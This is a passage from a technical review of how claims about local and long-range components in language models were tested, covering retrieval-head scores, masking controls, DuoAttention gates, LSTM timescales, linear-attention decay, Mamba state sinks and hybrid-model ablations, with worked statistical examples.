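Head 7 in layer 5 of one model does not correspond to any particular head in another, so the experimenter has to apply the same selection rule separately in each model. Suppose five models give contrasts of 0.10, 0.02, 0.08, −0.01 and 0.06 nats, each with an interval of ±0.01 over texts. The average is 0.05, and the 95% interval over models runs from about −0.01 to 0.11. The experimenter therefore cannot conclude that models of this design generally have the specialisation, even though the first model's result looks conclusive on its own.

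### Intervals for null results

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a component has no effect, because the experiment may have been too noisy to detect one. The experimenter should decide in advance what size of effect would matter and report a confidence interval. Suppose 0.05 nats is the smallest rise in far-dependent loss that would support claim 3, and removing the slow heads raises that loss by 0.01. If the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.10, the result is inconclusive. If it runs from −0.005 to 0.025, it rules out a rise of 0.05 or more, though self-repair may still be hiding the heads' contribution.

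Kadir and Sonntag's steering experiment gave an inconclusive null result. None of their 12 sets scored significantly higher than its matched random sets, but the random sets varied so widely that only a very high score would have been significant. The experiment shows that steering at this strength cannot identify the selected heads, but those heads could still have a moderate advantage that it could not detect.

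## How claims about local and long-range heads were tested in transformers

### Positional heads and pruning

Researchers classified attention heads by their behaviour before most models could read long documents. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita et al., 2019) studied the encoder of a translation model, the part that reads the source sentence. It called a head positional if, at least 90% of the time, the head's largest attention weight fell on the same position relative to the current word. In practice, this was the word just before or after it. Other heads tracked grammatical relations or rare words. The researchers then gave every head a gate that could close, penalised the model for open gates and continued training. The gates on the specialised heads closed last. On English–Russian translation, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation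 quality, by only 0.15 points.

This is good evidence that some strictly local heads are worth having, although the remaining heads could adapt during the extra training. Michel and colleagues removed heads from trained models without retraining in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). Many heads made no significant difference when removed, and some layers needed only one. Other heads may have compensated for the missing ones, as can happen in any ablation. Both studies used short texts, so neither could show that a head handles distant text.

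### The needle test and the copying score

The needle-in-a-haystack test hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that only the needle answers. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test to find the heads that retrieve the answer. In one needle, the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The researchers checked that the models could not answer the questions from their training alone.

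Each time the model generates an answer token that occurs in the needle, a head counts as copying it if the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The head's score is then

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten needle depths in the text. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1.

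The tests covered models from four families (Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5). Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything, and only 3% to 6% had a copying score above 0.1. In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 5% is about 50 heads. The finding that a small share of heads does most of the copying is well replicated, because it held across four families trained separately by different teams.

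The score depends only on which token receives a head's largest weight, which can be misleading. Suppose a head gives 0.45 of its weight to an attention sink and 0.40 to the right needle token. The head gets no credit for that token, even though the needle may supply nearly all the content of its output. A head that gives the right token only 0.06 gets full credit if every other token receives less.

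### Masking the retrieval heads

To find out whether the models need these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them, starting with the highest-scoring, and ran needle tests they had not used to select the heads. With 50 heads masked, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less.

Masking more heads changed the models' errors. At first they recalled only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park, and later they invented answers. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. The same head can therefore have a sink pattern on one input and a retrieval pattern on another, and its average attention distance would not show either pattern.

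Masking the retrieval heads also reduced scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Together, these results support claim 3, that the network uses the set. General damage is an unlikely explanation because masking random heads did not have the same effect. However, Wu and colleagues say only that the random heads were not retrieval heads, so differences between layers could account for part of the gap.

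The results do not establish claim 4, that the network uses these heads more for distant text than for recent text. The needles lay about 13,000 tokens back on average, so a head had to attend to distant text to score highly. But a head that copies from any distance would also score highly, and masking it would also make the model fail on distant needles. Suppose masking a set of heads cuts accuracy from 98% to 30% when the needle is 20,000 tokens back, and from 99% to 32% when it is 100 tokens back. These heads specialise in copying at any distance, but an experimenter who tested only distant needles would probably call them long-range heads.

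Wu and colleagues' own results suggest that retrieval heads do matter at short range. They masked these heads in a Mistral model and tested it on several question sets, including GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Masking made little difference when the model answered directly, but when it reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell considerably and it often missed facts stated in the question. A GSM8K problem is usually a few sentences long, so those facts were probably no more than a few hundred tokens back.

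They also take the fluency of the invented answers as a sign that masking leaves the model's general language ability intact. But fluency is a coarse measure. If masking raised the loss by 0.3 nats on tokens that depend on nearby context, the right token would still be 74% as likely as before, and the text might read well. Measuring the loss on those tokens directly would show whether masking makes the model worse at predicting them.

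### DuoAttention

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieval heads by their use of distant tokens rather than by copying. A head is a retrieval head if restricting its attention to the first few tokens and the most recent ones significantly changes the model's output. All other heads are streaming heads, and restricting their attention in this way saves memory.

They find the retrieval heads by learning a gate α between 0 and 1 for each head:

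head output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × attention to the first and most recent tokens only

All the gates start at 1, and the model's own weights stay fixed. While the gates are being learned, the restricted version covers the first 128 tokens and the last 256. The training texts are long book passages with ten random passkeys hidden in them, each 32 words long, and the model has to repeat all ten at the end. Training adjusts the gates to minimise

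squared change in the model's final hidden state on the passkey tokens + 0.05 × sum of the gates

The first term keeps a gate open if the model needs that head to read the middle of the text, and the second term closes the other gates.

DuoAttention tests heads by restricting their span. Closing a head's gate removes only its access to the middle of the text, so a head that copies from 100 tokens back can still do so. This tests distance more directly than masking whole heads does. In a preliminary experiment, restricting retrieval heads severely reduced the model's recall of a passkey, while restricting streaming heads had little effect.

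These results show that the network uses some heads' attention to distant tokens and can mostly do without that of others, which is half of a double dissociation. The other half would require showing that blocking recent tokens in streaming heads harms predictions that depend on nearby tokens more than blocking them in retrieval heads does.

Xiao and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B on short texts. On the knowledge test MMLU, it scored 79.35% with half its heads restricted and 79.38% with full attention. On a programming test, it scored 47.09% with the restriction and 47.85% without it. But the retrieval heads kept full attention in these tests, so the results don't show whether those heads also do short-range work.

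A gate value reflects a head's contribution to exact recall, because the loss counts only the tokens of random passkeys that the model has to repeat exactly. If a head helps the model follow an argument through a long document but contributes nothing to exact recall, training can close its gate without raising the loss. Xiao and colleagues chose passkeys because few tokens in ordinary text need distant context. Gates trained on ordinary text performed much worse in their tests on passkey recall and MMLU, but passkey recall naturally favours gates trained on passkeys.

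Their results were more reassuring on LongBench, which uses a wider range of long documents. On most tasks, performance was comparable to full attention when 25% of the heads in a Llama-2 model, or 50% in a Llama-3 model, could still attend to the whole text. The heads that Ghaddar and colleagues chose with hidden-item tasks carried over to LongBench less well. The models, windows and search methods all differed, so it is hard to tell how well heads chosen for exact recall work for other uses of long text.

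Xiao and colleagues choose what share of heads should keep full attention, then set the gate threshold to produce that share, so the figures of 25% and 50% are not counts of naturally distinct heads. The difference between the two models may also come from how they store keys and values. In Llama-3-8B, each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values, so one gate covers all four and must stay open if any of them needs distant text. If 25% of individual heads needed it and were distributed at random, 68% of the groups would contain at least one.

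A closed gate also doesn't prove that a head carries no useful distant information, because the penalty on open gates encourages training to choose between heads that duplicate each other. For example, two heads might both be able to fetch a passkey, so that restricting either one raises the first term of the loss by only 0.01, while restricting both raises it by 0.50.

| Gates | Change in output | Penalty | Total |
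|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One closed | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Both closed | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The total is lowest when one gate closes, and if the heads are nearly identical, which one closes may be random. One head then counts as a retrieval head and the other as a streaming head, although they do the same thing.

### Different scores choose different heads

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) object that the copying score misses heads that find relevant text without repeating it word for word. Their score looks at the question tokens instead of the answer tokens:

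query-focused score = attention weight from a question token to the relevant passages, averaged over the question's tokens

Each head's query-focused score was computed on 70 questions about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the 32 heads with the highest query-focused scores made the model fail almost completely on the needle-in-a-haystack test. Masking the 32 heads with the highest copying scores did much less harm, even though the copying score is derived from that test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between the two methods was clear with 16 heads masked and smaller with 32.

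Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, argue that a useful head should also ignore irrelevant passages. If s⁺ is a head's attention to the right passage and s⁻ its attention to a wrong one,

contrastive score = exp(s⁺/t) / [exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(s⁻/t)]

where the sum runs over the wrong passages and t sets how sharply the score separates them. Suppose head P gives 0.30 of its attention to the right passage and 0.50 to a wrong one, while head Q gives 0.20 and 0.05. The query-focused score ranks P higher. With t = 0.1, the contrastive scores are 0.12 for P and 0.82 for Q.

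The table compares the heads that rank highest under each of the three scores in Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the overlap expected between two random lists of the same length.

| Scores compared | Source | Heads in each list | Shared | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and query-focused | Zhang and colleagues | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| Copying and query-focused | Zhang and colleagues | 64 | 32 | 4 |
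| Copying and contrastive | Tran and colleagues | 8 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Copying and contrastive | Tran and colleagues | 32 | 16 | 1 |
| Query-focused and contrastive | Tran and colleagues | 8 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Query-focused and contrastive | Tran and colleagues | 32 | 27 | 1 |

Half of the top 32 heads by the copying score are also in the top 32 by the contrastive score, 16 times as many as expected by chance, but the two top eights share no heads. The choice of score therefore affects which heads rank highest more than which heads are identified as retrieving at all.

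Sampling noise explains little of the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their selection on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the lists shared 51 to 53 of their top 64 heads. The choice of questions matters somewhat. Tran and colleagues' figures imply that their copying and query-focused lists share at least 11 of the top 32 heads, while Zhang and colleagues found 8 shared heads in the same model.

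The scores may also measure different stages of retrieval. A model can locate the relevant passage while it reads the question and copy from it later, while it writes the answer. The query-focused score measures only the first stage, and the copying score measures only the second. This could explain why masking the query-focused heads does more harm, since a model can't copy from a passage it hasn't located.

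Tran and colleagues tested their heads by using the attention weights to rank documents by relevance. On a scale from 0 to 100, the contrastive heads averaged 52.1, the query-focused heads 51.3, the copying heads 50.0 and all heads together 50.2. These scores show which heads' attention best indicates relevance, but not whether the model relies on those heads when it answers.

They also found that removing the last half of the model's layers barely affected the ranking. This was inevitable in Llama, because the eight contrastive heads are in layers 8 to 14 and removing later layers can't change their attention.

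Their lists also show that heads within a layer can differ. In Mistral-7B, four of the eight heads with the highest copying scores were in layer 18, which has 32 heads. Those four share one set of keys and values, so they are not independent examples. *HydraHead* (June 2026) also describes layers that mix critical heads with replaceable ones. A claim about a whole layer may therefore be true of only a few of its heads.

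### Heads that retrieve only some tokens

All these scores average a head's behaviour over many inputs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying rule to one generated token at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, and 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at some step. They measured how far the active heads matched a fixed list of the top 20, using the Jaccard similarity:

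similarity = heads in both sets / heads in either set

The average was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when Lin and colleagues extended the fixed list to 100 heads. They conclude that even a longer fixed list misses most of the active heads.

If 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 100, the similarity between the two sets is only 13/100, or 0.13. The observed 0.12 is close to that maximum, so nearly all the active heads at a typical step must be among the fixed top 100. With the list of 20, a similarity of 0.35 means that roughly eight or nine of the 13 active heads are on the list. The active set changes from token to token, with a similarity of only 0.28 between consecutive steps, but most of the changes take place within a stable pool. The many other heads that copied at some point did so rarely.

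Lin and colleagues also masked the heads that were active for each token. They ran the model once, found the heads that had copied, masked them and generated the token again. This did far more harm than masking the same number of heads, on average, chosen from the fixed list or at random. They conclude that the fixed heads cannot replace the active ones.

However, this comparison favours the active heads, because the experimenters select them for attending to the token the model is about to produce and then test them on that same token. The number of masked heads is also equal only on average. At a step where 25 heads copy, the experiment masks all 25 of them, but only about 13 from the fixed list.

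In another experiment, a probe predicted the five most active heads from the model's hidden state, so the selection did not depend on the answer. The model then answered questions using only the parts of the text that those heads attended to. Answers were scored by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted heads scored 56%, compared with 51% for a fixed set of five heads. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed set scored higher, at 54% compared with 50%. In the other three models, the predicted heads scored higher by less than 2 points. Choosing heads for each token may help, but the benefit is much smaller than the masking experiment suggests.

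### Masking across context lengths

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, studied models that read text and images together. Since a model cannot copy a word from a photograph, they used the query-focused score and subtracted each head's score on the uninformative question "N/A". The subtraction removes attention that a passage would receive regardless of the question. They selected the top 5% of heads separately at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

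The heads selected depended partly on context length. Averaged over six models, 71% of the heads chosen at 8,000 tokens were also chosen at 128,000 for text, and 60% for images. This could mean that some heads specialise in longer contexts, so Li and colleagues tested each set at the other length in Qwen3-VL-8B, masking 58 heads at a time.

| Heads chosen at | Tested at | Text accuracy after masking | Image accuracy after masking |
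|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100,000–131,000 tokens | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| 128,000 tokens | 8,000–35,000 tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Masking the heads chosen at the longest length harmed performance just as much on the shorter texts, which counts against the idea that these heads serve only very distant text. The two sets share most of their heads, and the shared heads may explain why masking either set caused failures at both lengths. Masking only the heads unique to each length would test specialisation better. Even 8,000 tokens is long by the standards of most claims about local heads, so these results do not include a proper short-range condition.

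Li and colleagues used stronger controls than the earlier studies. Masking random heads from the same layers hurt performance less than masking the selected heads, so layer alone doesn't explain the effect. They also blocked only the selected heads' attention from the question and answer to the evidence, leaving the heads' other functions intact. This also hurt performance substantially, which is better evidence that the heads retrieve information than the harm from masking them entirely.

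The tests on long documents show why random controls matter. Masking the retrieval heads cut the score on one set from 48.2% to 5.7%, a drop of 42.5 points. Masking random heads cut it to 32.2%, so about 16 points of that drop could come from general damage. Masking the top 10% of heads instead of the top 5% often made the model repeat a phrase until it ran out of space, which means it had lost more than its access to distant text.

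### A stable pool with changing roles

If retrieval heads are a fixed kind of head, the same heads should qualify after further training and on different inputs. There is good evidence that they do after further training. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the scores of a base model's heads and those of versions trained further for chat or longer texts. Li and colleagues found that 46 of the 58 top text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B were already in the top 5% of heads in Qwen3-8B, the text-only model it came from.

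Wu and colleagues also report correlations below 0.1 between model families, which they attribute to differences in training. But head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so low correlations were to be expected.

Only a small set of heads stayed the same across inputs. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every context tested, while weaker heads copied only certain tokens or only in certain contexts. The top heads also varied with the kind of evidence. Li and colleagues found that the top heads for text and for images overlapped by 51% on average. The overlap was 79% between ordinary text and text printed inside an image, so the choice of heads seems to depend more on the content than on whether it arrives as an image.

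The evidence best fits the view that attention heads perform retrieval to different degrees. A few do so almost whenever the task calls for it, and a larger, fairly stable group does so on some inputs. The score and its threshold determine which heads rank highest and where the list ends. Although retrieval heads are more than an artefact of one test, any list of them depends heavily on the test that produced it.

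The role is also not defined by distance. Of these methods, only DuoAttention's gates isolate the effect of attending to distant tokens, and they do so mainly for exact recall. None of the experiments compares the harm to tokens that depend on distant context with the harm to tokens that depend on nearby context, so claims 4 and 5 remain open.

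## How claims about memory channels were tested in recurrent and hybrid models

### Timescales set before training

Most studies measure how long the units of a finished network remember. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, set the timescales before training instead, and then checked what the units did. When an LSTM unit receives no input, its forget gate depends only on a constant called the bias, b, which gives

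retention time = 1 / ln(1 + e^(−b))

Mahto and colleagues gave the 1,150 units in the middle layer of a three-layer LSTM retention times ranging up to thousands of words, with 80% of them below 20 words. They set these times through the units' biases, which they kept fixed during training. A bias of 4.6 gives a retention time of 100 words, and a bias of 0.93 gives 3 words.

They chose this spread because the statistical dependence between words falls roughly as a power of the distance between them. A single unit forgets exponentially, which is much faster at long range, but many units together can produce a power law:

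average of e^(−t/T) over the units = (t + 1)^(−d)

This holds if the retention times T follow an inverse gamma distribution, with density T^(−d−1) e^(−1/T) / Γ(d). Mahto and colleagues used d = 0.56, so on average the units retain 7.5% of an input after 100 words. The distribution has one peak and a long tail, so the network had no separate groups of fast and slow units.

Fixing the biases did not guarantee these retention times, because a forget gate also depends on the current word and the layer's previous output, and training could have made those inputs override the bias. Mahto and colleagues therefore averaged each unit's forget gate over test text and converted the average to a retention time. The measured times correlated strongly with the assigned ones. Averaging before converting overstates the memory of a unit whose gate sometimes closes. Another test avoided this problem by removing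 single words from the text and tracking how quickly the effect on the stored values faded. The effect faded more slowly in units with longer assigned times.

In an ordinary LSTM, with no assigned timescales, over 90% of units had timescales below 10 words after training. When the same network was trained on artificial text in which only the previous word helps to predict the next, its timescales clustered around half a word. Training therefore adjusted this network's timescales to the text, whereas the heads of Gated DeltaNet largely kept their initial ones.

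### Removing units by timescale

Mahto and colleagues divided the middle layer into 23 groups of 50 units by assigned retention time, and set the output of each group to zero in turn. Removing units with retention times of 20 to 300 words did the most harm to predictions of rare words. Units with retention times of 5 to 10 words mattered more for words of medium frequency, and units with retention times below one word mattered more for the most common words.

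The groups were equal in size and came from the same layer, so each is a reasonable control for the others. Output size is also unlikely to explain the results, because the biases made slow units take in less of each new input, and their stored values should therefore not have grown larger than those of fast units.

The experiment sorted words by frequency rather than by how distant a context they need. Rare words benefit more from distant text on average, but a rare name may depend only on the previous sentence. The result therefore suggests that slow units matter more for distant text (claim 4), but the experiment did not test this directly.

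Another experiment did control distance. An LSTM had to predict which closing brackets could come next in sequences with two kinds of bracket, which requires remembering the matching opening brackets. Assigning the timescales made little difference when the brackets in every pair were less than 75 symbols apart. With longer gaps, the network with assigned timescales predicted 5% to 10% more sequences correctly. This is good evidence that having slow units helps at long range, although Mahto and colleagues did not report removing groups of units in this task.

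### Two groups of channels in a copying task

Linear attention layers, such as Gated DeltaNet, are recurrent layers that store key–value pairs in a fixed-size matrix. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained single layers of six designs to copy 4,096 random tokens. Each layer had eight heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix. The researchers froze the matrices once the layer had read the tokens, so all the forgetting happened during reading.

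The last column below shows what happened when they fixed every decay factor to 1 during reading, without retraining.

| Layer | Decay factors | Erases when it writes | Copied correctly | Decay fixed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | None | No | 91.4% | Already 1 |
| DeltaNet | None | Yes | 90.4% | Already 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | Yes | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention, head version | One per head | No | 83.7% | 83.7% |
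| Gated linear attention, channel version | One per channel | No | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One per channel | Yes | 48.5% | 0.4% |

In the two designs with a decay factor for each channel, the channels fell into two separate groups. Half-lives were below one token for 30.7% of channels in gated linear attention and 43.7% in Kimi Delta Attention. Almost all the others kept at least 95.8% of their contents over 4,096 tokens, which means retention times of at least 95,000 tokens. Fewer than 0.4% of channels lay between the two groups.

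The timescales of these channels form two groups even on a logarithmic scale, unlike those in Mahto and colleagues' LSTM. A channel that empties within a token holds almost nothing of a text 4,096 tokens long, so the slow channels have to store nearly all of it rather than share it with the fast ones. Lindqvist and Orvieto conclude that the fast channels failed to learn long retention, which left each head with less usable memory (about 89 of 128 channels in gated linear attention and 72 in Kimi Delta Attention).

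Fixing the decay to 1 made no difference in the designs with one factor per head, because their heads had already learned to retain almost everything. The losses in the other two designs may have occurred because the change filled channels that the rest of the layer had learned to treat as empty. This is a simpler explanation than that the fast channels were useful at short range.

This may also explain why Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy fell so much more. Like Gated DeltaNet, it subtracts what all the channels hold for the current key before it writes. Old contents in the normally empty channels would distort that subtraction and so damage what the slow channels store. Gated linear attention doesn't subtract anything before writing, and its accuracy fell by only 8 points.

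### A preference for recent items without decay

DeltaNet has no decay, yet it copied 92.9% of tokens correctly in the last eighth of the text and 87.6% in the first eighth. Gated DeltaNet, with half-lives of over a billion tokens, had a similar gap (90.6% and 85.3%). In the channel version of gated linear attention, nearly a third of the channels lost their contents almost immediately, but accuracy was about the same in the last eighth (67.7%) and the first (65.9%).

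The preference for recent items is therefore more closely associated with erasure than with decay. In smaller models, the three designs that erase when they write copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. Plain linear attention and the channel version of gated linear attention copied the first 16 slightly more accurately than the last 16.

Erasure can look like decay. If the keys are random vectors of 128 numbers and erasure is at full strength, each new write removes 1/128 of an older value on average, the same loss as from a decay factor of 0.992. A researcher who looked only at the model's behaviour would infer a retention time of about 128 tokens, even though the true decay factor is 1. The trained DeltaNet must erase much less per write, since it still recalled most of the earliest tokens.

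A model's better recall of recent items is therefore not evidence that its channels decay, or that some of them specialise in recent text. Researchers have to read the decay factors directly and measure erasure separately, for example by changing one early token and tracking the resulting difference in the stored matrix. These results come from one trained single-layer model per design, but one clear case of recency without decay is enough to show that the inference is invalid.

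Lindqvist and Orvieto also show that slow decay does not imply long-range use. They trained a DeltaNet language model of about 340 million parameters, in which no channel decays. They then had it repeat a passage of 2,048 tokens, supplying the correct previous tokens at every step. The model correctly predicted 56% of the tokens, not much more than the roughly 50% it could predict without having seen the passage. A comparable transformer correctly predicted 95.4%.

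After extra training on copying, the same DeltaNet predicted 99.8% of the tokens even in passages twice as long. Its memory had already been large and slow enough, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use it for copying.

### The "state sink" in Mamba-2

In Mamba, a large step size clears a channel's state and writes the current token strongly into it. Jiang and Zhang studied heads whose step size is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the start-of-text marker. They call this pattern a state sink, after the attention sink. Their study is about boundaries rather than distance, but it tests the same kind of inference, which uses an easily measured property to identify the heads responsible for a behaviour.

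They measured each head's step-size signal (before the function that makes it positive) on four classes of token, and compared it with the head's average on other tokens. A head counted as a specialist in the opening marker if the signal rose by more than 0.5 for that class and no other. In the largest Mamba-2 model, 254 of 5,120 heads qualified. Jiang and Zhang registered their main predictions and a grid of 12,096 experimental conditions in advance, and ran half of the grid. Three of the predictions concerned measurement alone:

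| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Components whose state survives longer have fewer large steps (correlation below −0.3) | Held in the two larger Mamba-2 models (−0.44), not in the smallest (−0.28) or in any Mamba-1 model |
| At least three of four other measures select similar components (Jaccard similarity above 0.4) | Failed, with similarities of 0.07 to 0.15, where chance gives about 0.05 |
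| Step sizes have two peaks by at least three of four tests, in over half of the cases | Held in 87% to 100% of cases, but in only 42% for the largest Mamba-2 model if all four tests must agree |

The failed prediction matters most for claims about memory, because two of the four measures, LongMamba's state survival and the learned decay parameter, are also ways to find slow components. Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of 0.15 share about a quarter of their entries. Researchers who use different measures may therefore give the same name to largely different sets of heads.

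### Two sets of heads with similar effects

Jiang and Zhang silenced the specialist heads and compared the rise in loss with the average for 30 random sets of the same size. They did the same for a second set of equal size, made up of the heads with the highest activity. In the largest model, the two sets shared only 13 heads. This table gives the rise in loss above the random-set average, in nats, on the first eight tokens of a text and on newlines.

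| Mamba-2 model and tokens | Specialists | Rival set | Shared heads only | Specialists without shared heads | Rivals without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, opening tokens | 0.81 | 3.22 | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, opening tokens | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

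Silencing the rival set did at least as much harm in every row, so silencing the specialists cannot show that they are the only heads responsible. Jiang and Zhang conclude that a circuit found with a single measurement is not necessarily the only one.

In the columns without shared heads, newlines in the larger model are the only case where both remaining sets did more harm than random heads when removed. In the smaller model, removing the specialists without the shared heads did less harm than removing random heads. For opening tokens in the larger model, the rival set's effect came almost entirely from the 13 heads it shared with the specialists. The results therefore show that the selection rule missed important heads in most cases, but they rarely show two separate sets doing the same job.

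Jiang and Zhang recommend repeating this check whenever a claim depends on one measurement. For slow memory, a researcher could make two lists of heads, one selected by retention time and the other by how strongly their output changes when distant text changes, then remove the heads that appear on only one list.

### Changing the step size or the output

If the specialist heads matter because they react to boundaries, removing that reaction should do nearly as much harm as silencing them. In Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang removed the part of the step size that depends on the input and, in a separate test, replaced the step size with its median. Neither change altered the loss by more than 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the same heads' outputs changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. They added this comparison and the comparison with the rival set after the registered experiments.

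These results show that the network needs the heads but hardly needs the property used to identify them, a step size that varies with the input. The heads' memory may still matter, because they still store, decay and pass on information after either change to the step size.

Mamba-1 also showed a gap between changing the step size and silencing the output. Silencing the channels raised the loss on opening tokens by 3.97 nats in the smallest model, while using the median step size, which leaves the memory working, raised it by only 0.30 nats. Setting the whole step size to zero did almost as much harm as silencing (3.02 nats), but this was a more drastic intervention. It makes the decay factor 1 and the writing strength 0, so a state that starts empty stays empty, which is nearly the same as silencing the channel.

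### Needle retrieval after silencing the specialists

Jiang and Zhang also hid a needle in texts of 1,024 tokens, with ten trials at each of three depths. A trial counted as a success if the average loss on the answer's tokens was below 3.0 nats. The largest Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models each succeeded in all 30 trials when intact and in none with the specialists silenced. Silencing one random set of the same size left performance at 30 of 30.

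This collapse does not show that the specialists are long-range heads, because retrieval failed even for the nearest needles, which were only about 150 tokens from the end. Silencing the same heads also harmed predictions of the first eight tokens of a text, when there is no distant text to remember. The heads mattered at every distance Jiang and Zhang tested, and nothing in the results suggests that they matter more at long range.

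A stricter control silenced as many non-specialist components in each layer as there were specialists, choosing those with the largest average step-size signals. Retrieval stayed intact in Mamba-2 but was lost entirely in Mamba-1, so on this test the specialists are more distinctive in Mamba-2.

Jiang and Zhang nevertheless describe the Mamba-1 result as cleaner, because silencing the specialist channels raised the loss on opening tokens by 1.6 to 3.8 nats more than silencing random ones. The specialist channels are clearly important for opening tokens, but other channels in Mamba-1 may be just as important, because Jiang and Zhang tried the rival selection rule only on Mamba-2.

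### Removing attention or recurrence from hybrids

In hybrid models, the usual claim is that attention layers retrieve distant information and recurrent layers handle recent text. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each type of component from two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with Mamba-2 and attention side by side. These are the losses on Wikipedia text, in nats:

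| Model | Intact | Recurrent parts removed | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2.03 | 12.50 | 6.44 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 1.73 | 5.69 | 2.88 |

Both models use both recurrent and attention components, and removing the recurrent ones did more harm. In Qwen, however, this meant removing three times as many layers. The loss rose by about 0.6 nats per recurrent layer removed and 0.7 per attention layer removed. Skipping a layer in Qwen also removed its MLP. Falcon gives a fairer comparison because each removal took out 36 components and left the MLPs in place.

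Borobia and colleagues compared these results with the effect of removing layers at random. Removing six random layers from Qwen gave an average perplexity of 41,154, compared with 625 after removing the six attention layers. They suggest that removing one type of component can be less damaging than removing arbitrary layers, but caution that the random results varied widely.

One of the five random trials, which removed the first layer, accounts for nearly all of the difference. Its perplexity was 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350. In those four trials, removing random layers did less harm on average than removing the attention layers, so the comparison mostly shows how important the first layer is.

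Average accuracy over five benchmarks was about the same whichever type of component was removed. Qwen scored 20.2% without its recurrent layers, 21.0% without attention and 19.9% without 18 random layers. Many of the individual scores had fallen to about the level of guessing, where further damage would not lower them. But on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, removing recurrence did more harm than removing attention in both models. Falcon's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 26.5% without recurrence and to 36.9% without attention. On MMLU, a knowledge test, the depth of the removed components mattered more than their type in Falcon. Removing recurrence from the first third of the blocks cut accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, and removing attention there cut it to 27.8%. Removing either from the last third left accuracy above 53%.

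None of these measurements separates distant from recent text. Borobia and colleagues note that their prompts were short compared with what the models can handle, which limits any conclusion about long contexts. Their results support claim 3 for both types of component, but give little evidence of how the two types divide the processing of recent and distant text.

### Distance and exact cues

A comparison of losses on individual tokens suggests that distance alone may be the wrong way to describe the division. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared their transformer with language models of the same general design that used only recurrent layers. They sorted rare tokens on their second appearance in a text by distance from the first appearance and by whether the same token preceded both. The table shows by how many nats the losses of two recurrent models exceeded the transformer's.

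| Preceding token | Distance | DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1–511 tokens | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Different | 512 or more | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Same | 1–511 tokens | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| Same | 512 or more | +0.66 | +0.52 |

For DeltaNet, the gap tripled at greater distance when the preceding token was the same, but hardly changed when it was different. Attention had its clearest advantage when an exact cue pointed to something far back. These are separate models, so the table does not show what different layers do within a hybrid. But it suggests that an experimenter who sorts tokens only by distance could mistake better matching of exact cues for better long-range memory.

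Sorting the tokens by both distance and cue would show whether the attention layers in a hybrid specialise in matching or in distant information. If removing attention harms exact repetition at every distance, the attention layers specialise in matching. Harm that grows with distance for both kinds of cue would be better evidence for a division by range.

### Competition during training

If a hybrid model does divide work between its layers, the division may depend on which layers learned a task first. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model with two layers of Kimi Delta Attention and two of ordinary attention. The model had to repeat five random digits after a gap of either 64 or 8,192 spaces.

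To measure a layer's contribution, they ran the model on two inputs that differed only in the digit it had to retrieve, a or b. They replaced the layer's output at the answer position in the first run with its output from the second, and computed

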